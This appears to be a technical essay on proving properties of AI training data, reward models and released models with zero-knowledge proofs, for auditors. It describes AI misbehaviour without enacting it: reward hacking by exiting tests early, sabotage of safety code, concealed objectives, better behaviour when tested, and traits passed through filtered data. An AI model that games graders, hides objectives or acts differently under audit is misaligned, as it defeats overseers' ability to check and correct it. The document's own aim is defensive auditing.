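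This stronger method would complicate a proof about data, because the developer has to feed the model text about a subject in order to suppress it. A predicate that forbids flagged documents would therefore reject the safer model. The training proof would have to distinguish between documents the model learned from and documents used to push its predictions the other way, which differ only in the sign of the gradient step.

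Results for models of biological sequences are less encouraging. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms from its training data. Without fine-tuning the model, the researchers fitted a simple linear predictor to its internal representations. The predictor could still estimate how dangerous a virus was and what its mutations would do, about as well as one fitted to a model trained without filtering. Perhaps the remaining genomes share enough structure with the missing ones for the model to learn these properties anyway. A valid proof that such a model's training data contained no dangerous viruses would therefore reveal little about what a user could extract from the model.

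Even for language models, the evidence concerns knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other groups that filtered out toxic and generally harmful text. After safety training, those groups' models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be kept from learning a fact by removing the few documents that contain it, whereas a tendency, such as complying with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge and can arise from many kinds of text. A safety set is supposed to shape tendencies, so the success of the biology filter is weak evidence that a clean score on a safety set would predict good behaviour.

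## Experiments in which harmless-looking data changed behaviour

Two experiments from 2025 contradict the assumption that a dataset without objectionable examples won't teach objectionable behaviour. The labels and classifiers discussed so far rely on this assumption when they judge a dataset one example at a time. In one experiment, a model picked up another model's preferences from lists of numbers. In the other, training on a dataset of insecure code made a model broadly malicious, while training on a second dataset containing the same code largely did not.

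### Number sequences from a biased teacher

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the first result in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025). Nature published the study in 2026, according to Hughes, in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*. The experiment uses two copies of the same base model, called the teacher and the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated it in these steps:

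1. The teacher gets a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) telling it to love a certain animal.
2. The researchers ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators in the requested format.
4. The student trains on 10,000 of the remaining requests and answers, without seeing the teacher's system prompt.
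5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

In the original experiment, a small OpenAI model named owls in over 60% of its answers, up from about 12%. Cloud and colleagues also tried a teacher that earlier fine-tuning had made malicious, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave some malicious answers to ordinary questions.

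The filter in step 3 is about as strict as a predicate on content can be. A developer could easily prove that every answer in a committed dataset contains only short numbers and commas. The owl data and the malicious teacher's data would both pass.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the result. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes a small training step d that lowers some loss, for example one that is low when the model praises owls. The student then takes a small step to imitate the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all. If it minimises the squared difference between the outputs, its step is proportional to JᵀJd, where the matrix J gives the effect of each weight on each output. Multiplying the two steps entry by entry and adding up the results gives

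```
d · (JᵀJ d) = |J d|² ≥ 0
```

The result is a square, so it can't be negative, and the student never moves away from the teacher. Unless the result is zero, the student's step also lowers the owl loss. The inputs affect only J, so they can be lists of numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its J differs from the teacher's and the result can be positive or negative. The theorem covers a single small step and doesn't give the size of the effect after thousands of steps on sampled text.

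### Why a shared base model matters

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the system prompt shifts the teacher's internal activations in roughly one direction, and that the student learns to shift its own in nearly the same direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers, almost all of the effect disappeared.

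The direction for a trait depends on the model, because different models represent the same concept differently. Blank and colleagues tested this with the open models Qwen and OLMo. Adding OLMo's direction for a trait made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had generated with that trait, so training on those numbers would not push OLMo toward that direction.

This account also predicts which traits will fail to transfer. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the direction to the model never made it name the animal, and training on the numbers didn't either. But the account may be incomplete. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the best steering vector raised a model's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 48.8%, while subliminal learning raised it to 59.8%. In the same paper, subliminal learning also transferred a backdoor and a tendency to hack in an agentic task,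 so the effect isn't limited to favourite animals.

### When the effect fails

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. With the same prompt at test time, 50.4% of the fine-tuned model's answers mentioned wolves. With no system prompt, only 12.9% did, compared with 8.9% before training. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, and none when they updated all the weights instead of training a LoRA adapter. The effect peaked at a medium LoRA rank, and they concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA training.

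Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the peak. They tuned the learning rate separately for each width, because narrower corrections need higher rates, and the effect then fell steadily as the width grew. When trained on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the narrowest possible correction named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

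However, Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning does transfer the trait when given orders of magnitude more distinct examples. Penalties that keep the weights small or close to their starting values also strengthened the transfer, though one might expect them to limit side effects.

VeriLoRA is the most practical proof so far for fine-tuning a language model, but it covers LoRA corrections, where hidden traits transfer most easily. An auditor who accepts the proof because it is practical therefore also accepts the training method most prone to this transfer.

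Feng and colleagues saw weak transfer even when the teacher and student had different base models. They also describe a variant called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers ordinary instructions while favouring something, such as the United Kingdom. Simple rules and a language model given the target preference remove suspicious answers, but the student still picks up the preference, sometimes even when its base model differs from the teacher's. Later researchers found that people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the filtered data, so some of this transfer probably comes from an imperfect filter. A better filter might stop that part, but no filter that checks meaning would detect a preference for owls in a list of numbers.

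### Insecure code that nobody asked for

In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which later appeared at the machine learning conference ICML and, in revised form, in Nature. They fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes but doesn't mention them. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice.

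*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the test for misalignment, which uses eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and answers below 30 count as misaligned. Incoherent answers don't count. After training on insecure code, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled a coding task.

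Betley and colleagues trained other models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. They argued that giving a teacher the flawed code she asked for doesn't imply bad intentions, while giving it to a user without telling them about the flaws does.

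The original dataset, which made GPT-4o praise Nazis, has the same answers as the teaching dataset. Any predicate that checks only the answers must therefore return the same result for both, however good its classifier.

#### Later results on the teaching dataset

The teaching dataset can still cause misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it and confirmed that the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they put the same questions inside a sentence about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. For GPT-4o, only 0.3% of answers were misaligned with the classroom wording, so the result depends on the model.

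*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a replication that found no benefit from the teaching requests. Misalignment ranged from about 2% to 5% across the insecure-code runs and from 4.5% to 8% across the teaching runs. The uncertainty intervals are wide and overlap, and the insecure code itself had little effect in this setup. The replication is therefore weak evidence against the original contrast, which Dubiński and colleagues reproduced clearly in GPT-4.1.

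#### Misalignment from odd tastes

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports misalignment from training data that, unlike insecure code, contains nothing a code scanner would flag. The questions in the dataset are about taste in art, music and literature, and the assistant answers with unpopular preferences, such as out-of-tune recorder solos. Models trained on it became misaligned to some degree, while models trained on popular preferences did not. Checking how the answers relate to the requests would not reveal the problem either, because the requests are ordinary and the answers are honest replies to them.

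Tan and colleagues also reduced the misalignment by adding to the training data a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious and evil. They suggest that the prompt makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training does less to change the model's general character. A predicate that forbids instructions to be evil would reject this safer dataset and accept the original.

The remedy is incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code with the evil system prompt still misbehaved under some harmless system prompts, including an instruction to be a direct, honest assistant.

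### Predicates that would catch each dataset

Checks that cover more than single answers could catch the number sequences and the insecure code. The table is inferred from the experiments, since none of these researchers tested predicates inside a proof.

| Predicate | Numbers from a biased teacher | Insecure code nobody asked for | When the developer must commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer has a permitted format | Pass | Pass | Before the audit |
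| No answer contains insecure code | Pass | Fail, but so does the teaching version | Before the audit |
| Insecure code appears only where the user asked for it | Pass | Fail | Before the audit |
| Teacher and student have different base models | Fail | Pass | Before the audit, if both bases are public |
| A declared model wrote every answer under a declared, neutral system prompt | Fail | Probably fail | When generating the data |

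#### How the request relates to the answer

The third predicate is practical with existing tools. In the protocol from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the hash for each example already covers both the prompt and the answer, so a public classifier inside the proof could take both as input. At the earlier estimate of 25 seconds per example for a 400-million-parameter classifier, 6,000 examples would take about 42 hours on one processor. The developer doesn't need to have recorded anything when the data was written.

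Knowing what to check is difficult. An auditor who has read the paper by Betley and colleagues could ask for this predicate, but in 2024 nobody would have thought of it. A more general version, in which a classifier judges whether each answer serves the user's evident purpose, would cover more cases but make more mistakes.

#### Which model wrote the data

To prove that a particular model wrote an answer, the developer commits to the model's weights, the system prompt and the random seed, and then proves that running the model on the request with that seed gives exactly this answer. At the speed Xia and colleagues list for a 13-billion-parameter model, proving this for 200,000 examples of 300 tokens each would take about 272 days on one processor, or just over four days on 64.

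Most developers could not produce this proof for data they already have. They may have deleted the seeds or updated the model since. Even if they saved everything, the proof system's whole-number arithmetic can round differently from the original run and lead to a different token. The developer would have to generate the data in a way the proof can reproduce, and commit to the model, system prompt and seeds at that time. If the data came from another company's model, only that company could prove the computation. It would be simpler for that company to sign each answer, together with the model's name and the system prompt, when delivering it.

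Afterwards, the developer can prove the weaker statement that a committed model assigns a high probability to the answers, using a proof of loss like the one Liang and colleagues built. This would expose answers that the model was very unlikely to write, but it would probably not distinguish a neutral teacher from one with a hidden preference for owls, because their numbers look so similar.

Even a perfect record of the system prompt doesn't show how the teacher was trained. In the experiment by Cloud and colleagues, the malicious teacher was made malicious by fine-tuning, so it could have generated its numbers under a neutral prompt. The auditor would therefore also want a training proof for the teacher, and perhaps for the model that wrote the teacher's data.

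#### Whether teacher and student share a base

Proving a shared base is easy when both models are LoRA corrections to the same frozen weights, because the two training proofs then contain the same commitment. But the auditor wants proof that the bases differ. If both bases are well-known public models, their published weights and documentation may be enough to show this.

Checking whether two models share a base is much harder when the models are secret. A program could measure the distance between two committed sets of weights, since fine-tuned copies usually stay close to the original. But a developer could reorder the neurons within each layer and adjust the connections to match. The model would behave and learn in the same way, but its weights would look unrelated to the original's. Only proofs of how both bases were pretrained would rule this out, and those take far too much computation.

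A rule against training a model on data from another model with the same base could also do harm. The insecure code in the teaching dataset came from Anthropic's Claude. When Dubiński and colleagues replaced it with insecure code that GPT-4.1 had written itself, GPT-4.1's misalignment with the classroom wording fell from 8.0% to zero. The benefit was not consistent for Qwen3-32B, an open model. So data from the same model is sometimes the safest, but it is the most dangerous if that model has a hidden bias. The auditor should probably ask how the teacher was trained and instructed before asking which base model it came from.

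#### Who selected the data

Truthful records of who wrote each answer can still miss a bias that comes from selection. Feng and colleagues describe a method called logit-linear selection, which starts from an existing collection of preference pairs. For each pair, with request p, preferred answer r⁺ and rejected answer r⁻, it calculates how much a biasing system prompt s would push a model π towards the preferred answer:

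```
w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) - log π(r⁻ | p, s)] - [log π(r⁺ | p) - log π(r⁻ | p)]
```

If the model assigns the preferred answer twice the probability of the rejected one without the prompt, and three times the probability with it, then the pair's score w is ln 3 - ln 2, or about 0.41. Training on the pairs with the highest scores can give a student the bias, even though nobody wrote the answers for that purpose.

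To rule out this kind of selection, the developer would have to commit to the whole original collection and to the selection program, then prove that the program produced the training set. The same applies to generated data, because a developer could generate many neutral answers and keep only the ones that suit it. Committing only to the final dataset is not enough, because that commitment does not cover the rejected examples.

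The formula could also be used to test the finished dataset. An auditor could supply a list of worrying system prompts, and the developer could prove the average w for each, or a similar average for single answers. A high average for a prompt would suggest that it explains the data unusually well. This test needs only losses, which existing systems can prove, but the auditor has to guess the right prompt. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work that recovered a teacher's trait from its training data by searching for such a prompt automatically, so the auditor may not always have to guess.

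Reinforcement learning can pass on a hidden trait without any of these records revealing it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained only on its own answers still picked up another model's hidden trait through the scores that model gave. The records would correctly name the student as the author of every example.

### What content checks still catch

Researchers built the datasets in these experiments to produce the effect. In the subliminal learning experiment, the teacher model was explicitly told to love an animal and generated every training example, and the trait often vanished under a different system prompt. Real safety datasets mix material from people and several models, and their makers don't usually instruct a teacher model to be biased. Content checks still work against ordinary harmful material, as the experiment on filtering biology from pretraining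 data showed. It is therefore worth proving that a dataset satisfies a predicate excluding recipes for nerve agents, even if that predicate can't detect data that transmits a preference for owls.

However, mixing in harmless examples gives only limited protection. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on datasets that combined insecure code with examples of a helpful, harmless assistant. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions no more than 0.4% of the time. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The harmless examples had mostly taught the model to behave well when prompts did not resemble the insecure code.

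Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, the rate with the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, still several times the rate without that prompt. A developer could therefore prove that a safety set came last in training, and standard tests could still miss a small remnant of the earlier behaviour.

The auditor's best chance of finding such a remnant is to write test questions that resemble the bad training data. Dubiński and colleagues point out that somebody who doesn't know the data is unlikely to guess the right cues, and an auditor who sees only proofs doesn't know it. A program run inside the proof could solve part of this problem. It would pick random examples from the committed dataset, copy their system prompts and formatting onto the auditor's questions, run the released model on them and reveal only how many answers a public classifier judged misaligned.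 Existing proofs of model outputs would make this practical for a few hundred questions. This test would have found the coding and classroom cues, because both were present in the format of the training data.

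## Testing a committed reward model on questions chosen afterwards

A reward model is a program, so an auditor can study it by running it on test questions instead of judging the data behind it. The developer may not want to hand over the weights, and the auditor doesn't want the developer to see the questions early and adjust the reward model to suit them. zkLLMPoT, a protocol by Liang and colleagues, solves both problems for language models through commit-then-challenge, in which the developer commits to a model before seeing the questions. The protocol could probably do the same for reward models, though Liang and colleagues don't describe that use.

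### How zkLLMPoT proves a score

The protocol has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss on a text, and the range of values it will accept. The developer turns the measure and the model's public architecture into a circuit.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor picks test sequences and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on them, commits to the output of every layer, and proves that the committed weights give the claimed value.
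5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if the value lies in the agreed range.

The auditor should not have to repeat the billions of multiplications in step 4. zkLLMPoT avoids this with sumcheck, a method from the early 1990s for checking a long sum without adding it up. Suppose the developer claims that g(x, y) = 2 + 3x + 4y + 5xy adds up to 27 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The developer first sends g1, which sums over y only. The auditor checks that g1(0) and g1(1) add up to 27 and picks a random x, say 10. The developer then sends g2, the function that remains when x is 10, and the auditor checks it against g1(10) and picks a random y, say 7:

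```
g1(x) = g(x,0) + g(x,1) = 8 + 11x      g1(0) + g1(1) = 27
g2(y) = g(10,y) = 32 + 54y             g2(0) + g2(1) = 118 = g1(10)
g(10,7) = 410 = g2(7)
```

If the true total were not 27, the developer would have to send a false g1. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, and the auditor picks x from about 2^255 values, so the false line would almost certainly give a wrong value there. The error would carry over to the next round, and the last check would expose it. Four terms are too few to save any work, but a sum of 2^23 terms takes only 23 rounds.

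In zkLLMPoT, the terms are mostly products of weights and activations. The proof works backwards from the final score, turning a claim about each layer's output into one claim about its input and another about its weights. The developer proves the claims about weights by opening the commitment at single points, which doesn't reveal the weights. The auditor checks the last claim, about the model's input, against its own test sequences. For functions such as softmax, the proof uses public tables, as VeriLoRA does. Liang and colleagues put the chance that a false value is accepted at about 1 in 2^127.

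### What the timings cover

Liang and colleagues report that generating a proof on one A100 processor takes 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds at 13 billion parameters. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, but the developer can reuse that commitment in later audits.

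Each timing covers a single sequence of 512 tokens. Liang and colleagues calculated it by timing the main operations separately, on artificial integer data with the dimensions of real models, and adding up the results. They don't report the time for a complete proof of a real model processing real text. The total for 13 billion parameters is still plausible, since Xia and colleagues list 803 seconds for a model of that size and four times as many tokens.

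Proving time grows faster than the length of the text, which matters for models that write long chains of thought. Softmax alone takes 56% to 64% of the proving time, and its share of the work, like that of the other attention products, grows with the square of the length. At that rate, 1,024 tokens would take three to four times as long as 512, and an answer of 32,768 tokens would take more than a day even on one of the smaller models.

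The proof also describes a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole numbers. If the developer runs the original in floating point, the two can give slightly different scores.

### A predicate for a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer gives one number instead of scores for every possible next token. That layer accounts for at most 1.5% of the proving time, so replacing it would hardly change the cost. The auditor would prepare n test items, each with a prompt p, a safe answer a and an unsafe answer b, and the developer would prove that

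```
r(p, a) - r(p, b) > m
```

holds for at least a stated share of them, where r is the committed reward model. The margin m should exceed the rounding error, so that rounding can't decide close cases. The auditor learns whether the share is high enough but not the scores.

Each pair needs two passes through the reward model, one for each answer. 10,000 pairs therefore need 20,000 passes:

| Reward model | Time per pass | 10,000 pairs on one processor | Cost at $2 an hour |
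|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 s | 9.5–13.7 days | $460–$660 |
| 13 billion parameters | 131 s | 30 days | $1,460 |

These computing requirements are low, and the developer can spread the passes over many processors. The size of the proofs is a bigger nuisance. Each pass produces a proof of 17 to 20 megabytes, so the auditor of a small reward model would receive 350 to 420 gigabytes unless the developer merged the proofs, as Kaizen does for training steps.

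The auditor probably needs fewer than 10,000 pairs. If a reward model picks the safe answer in 95% of 1,000 pairs drawn at random from a pool, its rate across the whole pool is within about 1.4 percentage points of that, at 95% confidence. Testing 10,000 pairs reduces the margin to 0.4 points, but the larger sample is mainly useful for reporting each of fourteen harm categories separately.

The choice of pairs matters more than their number. A reward model that always scores refusals above other answers would pass a test made up only of dangerous requests, and a model trained on it might refuse to explain how to kill a computer process. The test should therefore include harmless requests where the better answer helps. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of reward models, includes 450 safety prompts. Each has one answer that declines and three that comply,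 so a reward model that always favoured refusals would apparently get full marks on them.

The auditor and developer also need rules for repeated testing. An auditor who submits one pair at a time learns one preference per proof, and could eventually use the results to train a copy of the hidden reward model. A minimum batch size would prevent most of this. The developer sees the questions and could train its next reward model on them, so every audit needs new questions.

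#### Whether the preference labels are honest

The auditor's test does not depend on how the developer collected its own preference labels, but the developer may want to prove something about those too. *Trustless Feedback* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to the privacy and integrity of crowdsourced feedback for reinforcement learning. *Evaluate and Guard the Wisdom of Crowds* (2023) describes an older protocol for crowdsourcing in general, in which the company that combines the workers' answers proves that it ran the agreed algorithm, so it can't give some workers more weight for its own benefit.

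Labellers can misreport their preferences even when their labels are counted correctly. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that with existing methods, a single labeller who misreports strategically can push the trained model arbitrarily far from what the labellers as a group want. They also proved that any method that gives labellers no reason to lie must, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best possible model, where k is the number of labellers. An auditor who tests the reward model on their own pairs might find errors caused by misreporting if those errors affect the subjects the test covers.

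### Does an accurate reward model train a safe model?

A reward model that passes the test may still be a poor guide to how a model trained with it will behave. How poor depends partly on how the developer uses the reward model.

One use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one to show. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on their benchmark, then had each one pick among 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.87. The seven tests covered skills such as mathematics and coding, so this is not direct evidence about safety, but the results would probably be related there too, because a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly always picks the best of the N.

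Accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models, and those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. When the reward model came from a different model family than the language model, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the language model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between leading reward models' scores on the first RewardBench and the results of training with them.

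#### Accurate but flat

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason. Suppose a reward model gives 0.501 to every safe answer and 0.500 to every unsafe one. It ranks all pairs correctly, but the language model gains almost nothing by switching from one kind to the other. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the speed of learning depends on how far apart they are for the answers the model is likely to write. Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the variance of the reward over the model's own answers. They proved that the time needed for any given improvement grows at least in proportion to

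```
variance^(-1/3)
```

so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold.

They also tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a strong public reward model in place of human judgement. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from a public dataset, and made another by flattening the public reward model's scores without changing their order. All rewards were on a common scale, so the choice of units does not explain the differences in variance.

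| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model's own answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the public dataset only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, flattened scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate but deliberately flattened reward model improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training prompts, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and -0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset. The negative correlation is due in large part to the flattened model and is based on only six reward models, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

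The reward model in the third row is the most worrying for an auditor because it does well on a public dataset but is right only 58.7% of the time on the answers it will score during training. Razin and colleagues found that such reward models were poor at training language models and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the language model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. The auditor should therefore draw test answers from the language model in training. The developer could commit to that model too, generate answers to the auditor's prompts, and let the auditor label them before the reward model scores them.

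The developer could prove the variance with the same forward passes by scoring, say, ten answers to each prompt. This would not detect a safety reward that is scaled down later in the process. Developers often add several rewards together, and a developer could multiply an excellent safety reward by 0.001 before adding it to a reward for pleasing customers. Everything proved about the safety reward would still be true, but it would barely affect the total. The proof therefore has to cover the total reward and the weight of each part.

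### Overoptimisation

Even with a good spread of scores, too much training against a reward model can make the trained model worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead of people to label the data for smaller proxy reward models. As they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

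For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives as

```
R(d) = d · (α - β · log d)
```

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the starting model's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β - 1), and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is e (about 2.7) times as far. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at a distance of 4.5 and returns to zero at 12.2.

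The same reward model can therefore help or harm, depending on how long the developer trains against it. An auditor who knows only the reward model's accuracy can't tell which side of the peak the released model is on. The developer could prove an estimate of d, because the KL divergence is the average difference between the starting and final models' losses on answers that the final model writes. This needs only forward passes through two committed models. To find the peak, however, the auditor would need a better judge than the reward model, such as people who label answers from several stages of training.

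A penalty on the distance is a common precaution, but Gao and colleagues found that it did not measurably raise the gold score reached at a given distance. Larger language models gained less from the training and overoptimised by about the same amount. More preference data should help, because it makes the proxy more accurate. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) fitted a law that includes the amount of data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A developer can prove the number of preference pairs in a committed dataset with little computation, so a law of this kind could help in interpreting that count, if it also holds for human labels.

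Developers that train directly on preference pairs have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the curve also fits these methods. An auditor of these developers would have no separate reward model to test.

### When a model learns to exploit errors

Overoptimisation lowers the quality of answers on average. A reward model's errors may also teach a more general lesson.

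In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained a language model on synthetic documents describing all 52, then used demonstrations and reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit 47 of them. The model began to exploit the other five as well, though it had not been rewarded for doing so. It also exploited new errors described in news articles placed in its prompt. It appeared to have learned to produce whatever reward models were described as scoring highly.

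An average over random pairs would be a poor way to find errors of this kind. A reward model that went wrong only on recipes could still score 99% if recipes made up 1% of the test. The experiment doesn't show how often such a tendency arises by itself, since Marks and colleagues explicitly taught the language model about the errors and used a simulated reward model that had them. They also trained the language model to conceal its objective.

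MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more natural case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments that allowed such cheating. One cheat was to exit the program early with a code that the test script treats as success. Once the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other ways, including cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code for safety research. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made its chat answers look fine, but the model still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

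The grader in these environments was a test script, which can be perfectly accurate on honest programs and still reward cheats, so testing it on honest solutions, correct or incorrect, would not reveal the problem. An auditor would have to submit known cheats and check that they earn no reward. This is easy under commit-then-challenge, but it depends on which cheats the auditor knows. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. Two developers could therefore use identical graders and get very different models, and a proof about the grader alone could not distinguish them.

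### Why reinforcement learning is the hardest training to prove

These tests show how a committed reward model behaves, but the developer may not have used that model in training. To prove that it did, the developer needs a training proof for reinforcement learning, which has to cover much more than a proof of fine-tuning on demonstrations.

In reinforcement learning, the developer can't commit to the training answers in advance, because the model generates them as it trains. The proof must show that the right version of the weights generated each answer, using random choices the developer couldn't manipulate. It must also show that the committed reward model produced the answer's score and that the update used this score. Developers often generate answers with slightly outdated weights to save time, so the proof also has to record which version generated each answer.

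For a rough estimate of a small run, suppose a developer trains a 13-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps with 512 answers per step, each at most 512 tokens long, and uses a reward model of the same size. Checking which model wrote an answer takes one pass over the finished text, or 131 seconds, and checking its score takes another 131. VeriLoRA needs up to 249 seconds to prove a training step on one example. All 512,000 answers would take about 8.3 years on one processor, or $145,000 at $2 an hour. A large company could pay that, but VeriLoRA would need an extension to handle the reinforcement-learning update, and long chains of thought would make the proofs many times more expensive.

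As with other model-written data, the developer would have to generate every answer in arithmetic that the proof can reproduce. If the model uses tools during training, the proof also needs the tools' responses. The developer can rerun a script in a sealed environment but can't recompute what a website returned earlier, so an independent party would have to record and sign the website's response.

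#### Cheaper evidence of use

A developer could instead commit during training to a log of every prompt, answer and score. The auditor would later pick rows at random and ask for proof that the committed reward model gives those scores. Proving 1,000 rows at 131 seconds each would take 36 hours on one processor. If the developer had used another reward model for 1% of the rows and its scores differed, the auditor would almost certainly find out. But the developer could keep an accurate and complete log and still update the weights with something else.

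Another check compares the reward model with the change in the language model. Razin and colleagues write the usual training goal as the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. If training reached the exact optimum of that goal, the final model π and the starting model π₀ would satisfy, for any two answers a and b to the same prompt,

```
λ · [ log(π(a)/π₀(a)) - log(π(b)/π₀(b)) ] = r(a) - r(b)
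```

Answers with higher rewards would have become more likely by a predictable amount. The developer could prove both the rewards and the changes in likelihood on the auditor's pairs using forward passes alone. Real training stops well before the optimum, and a similar reward model would fit almost as well, so a good match is only weak evidence that the developer used this one. A mismatch could have an innocent explanation. But if answers with low rewards had become consistently more likely, the auditor would have good reason to ask why.

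### Proving the released model's answers directly

The auditor could test the released language model instead of the reward model. People who label the released model's answers to check for overoptimisation are already judging the behaviour that matters. zkLLMPoT was built for this kind of test, but the idea is older. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang et al., 2023) reports a proof for an image classifier's prediction and protocols for verifying a model's accuracy.

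In a direct test, the developer commits to the released weights and a source of randomness, and the auditor then picks 1,000 requests. The developer proves that the committed model wrote each answer. Either a public classifier judges the answers inside the proof, or the auditor reads them. With the 13-billion-parameter model and the earlier estimate of 25 seconds for a small classifier, the test would take 43 hours on one processor and cost about $87. The cost doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model, so the method works equally well after reinforcement learning. The auditor also doesn't have to make uncertain inferences from a reward model's accuracy to the trained model's behaviour.

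If the weights are public, the auditor can run the model without any proof. If the auditor can only send questions over the internet, the proof shows that the answers came from the committed weights rather than from a better-behaved model that the developer keeps for audits.

Direct proof is clearly the better way to check whether a model refuses a particular set of requests, but its weakness is the requests the auditor didn't test. If none of 10,000 random requests gets a harmful answer, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.03%. On a service with 100 million requests a day, that still allows up to about 30,000 harmful answers a day. A deliberate trigger is even harder to find. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^23 possible five-token phrases, so random testing will not find the right one.

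A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. The proof would still be valid, because the model did give those answers. Artificial questions make a test easier to recognise, so an auditor could ask the developer to commit to a log of real users' requests and draw the test questions from that log. The proof could keep the requests hidden and reveal only the number of harmful answers. Such a test would resemble ordinary use, though it would seldom include rare requests.

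The hidden-objective experiment suggests how much an auditor misses by looking only at answers. Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective through the small part of the data that described the reward-model errors. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and it did not find the objective. One team is little evidence, and the explicit documents made the task easier for the others, but a proof about answers gives an auditor no more insight than the fourth team had.

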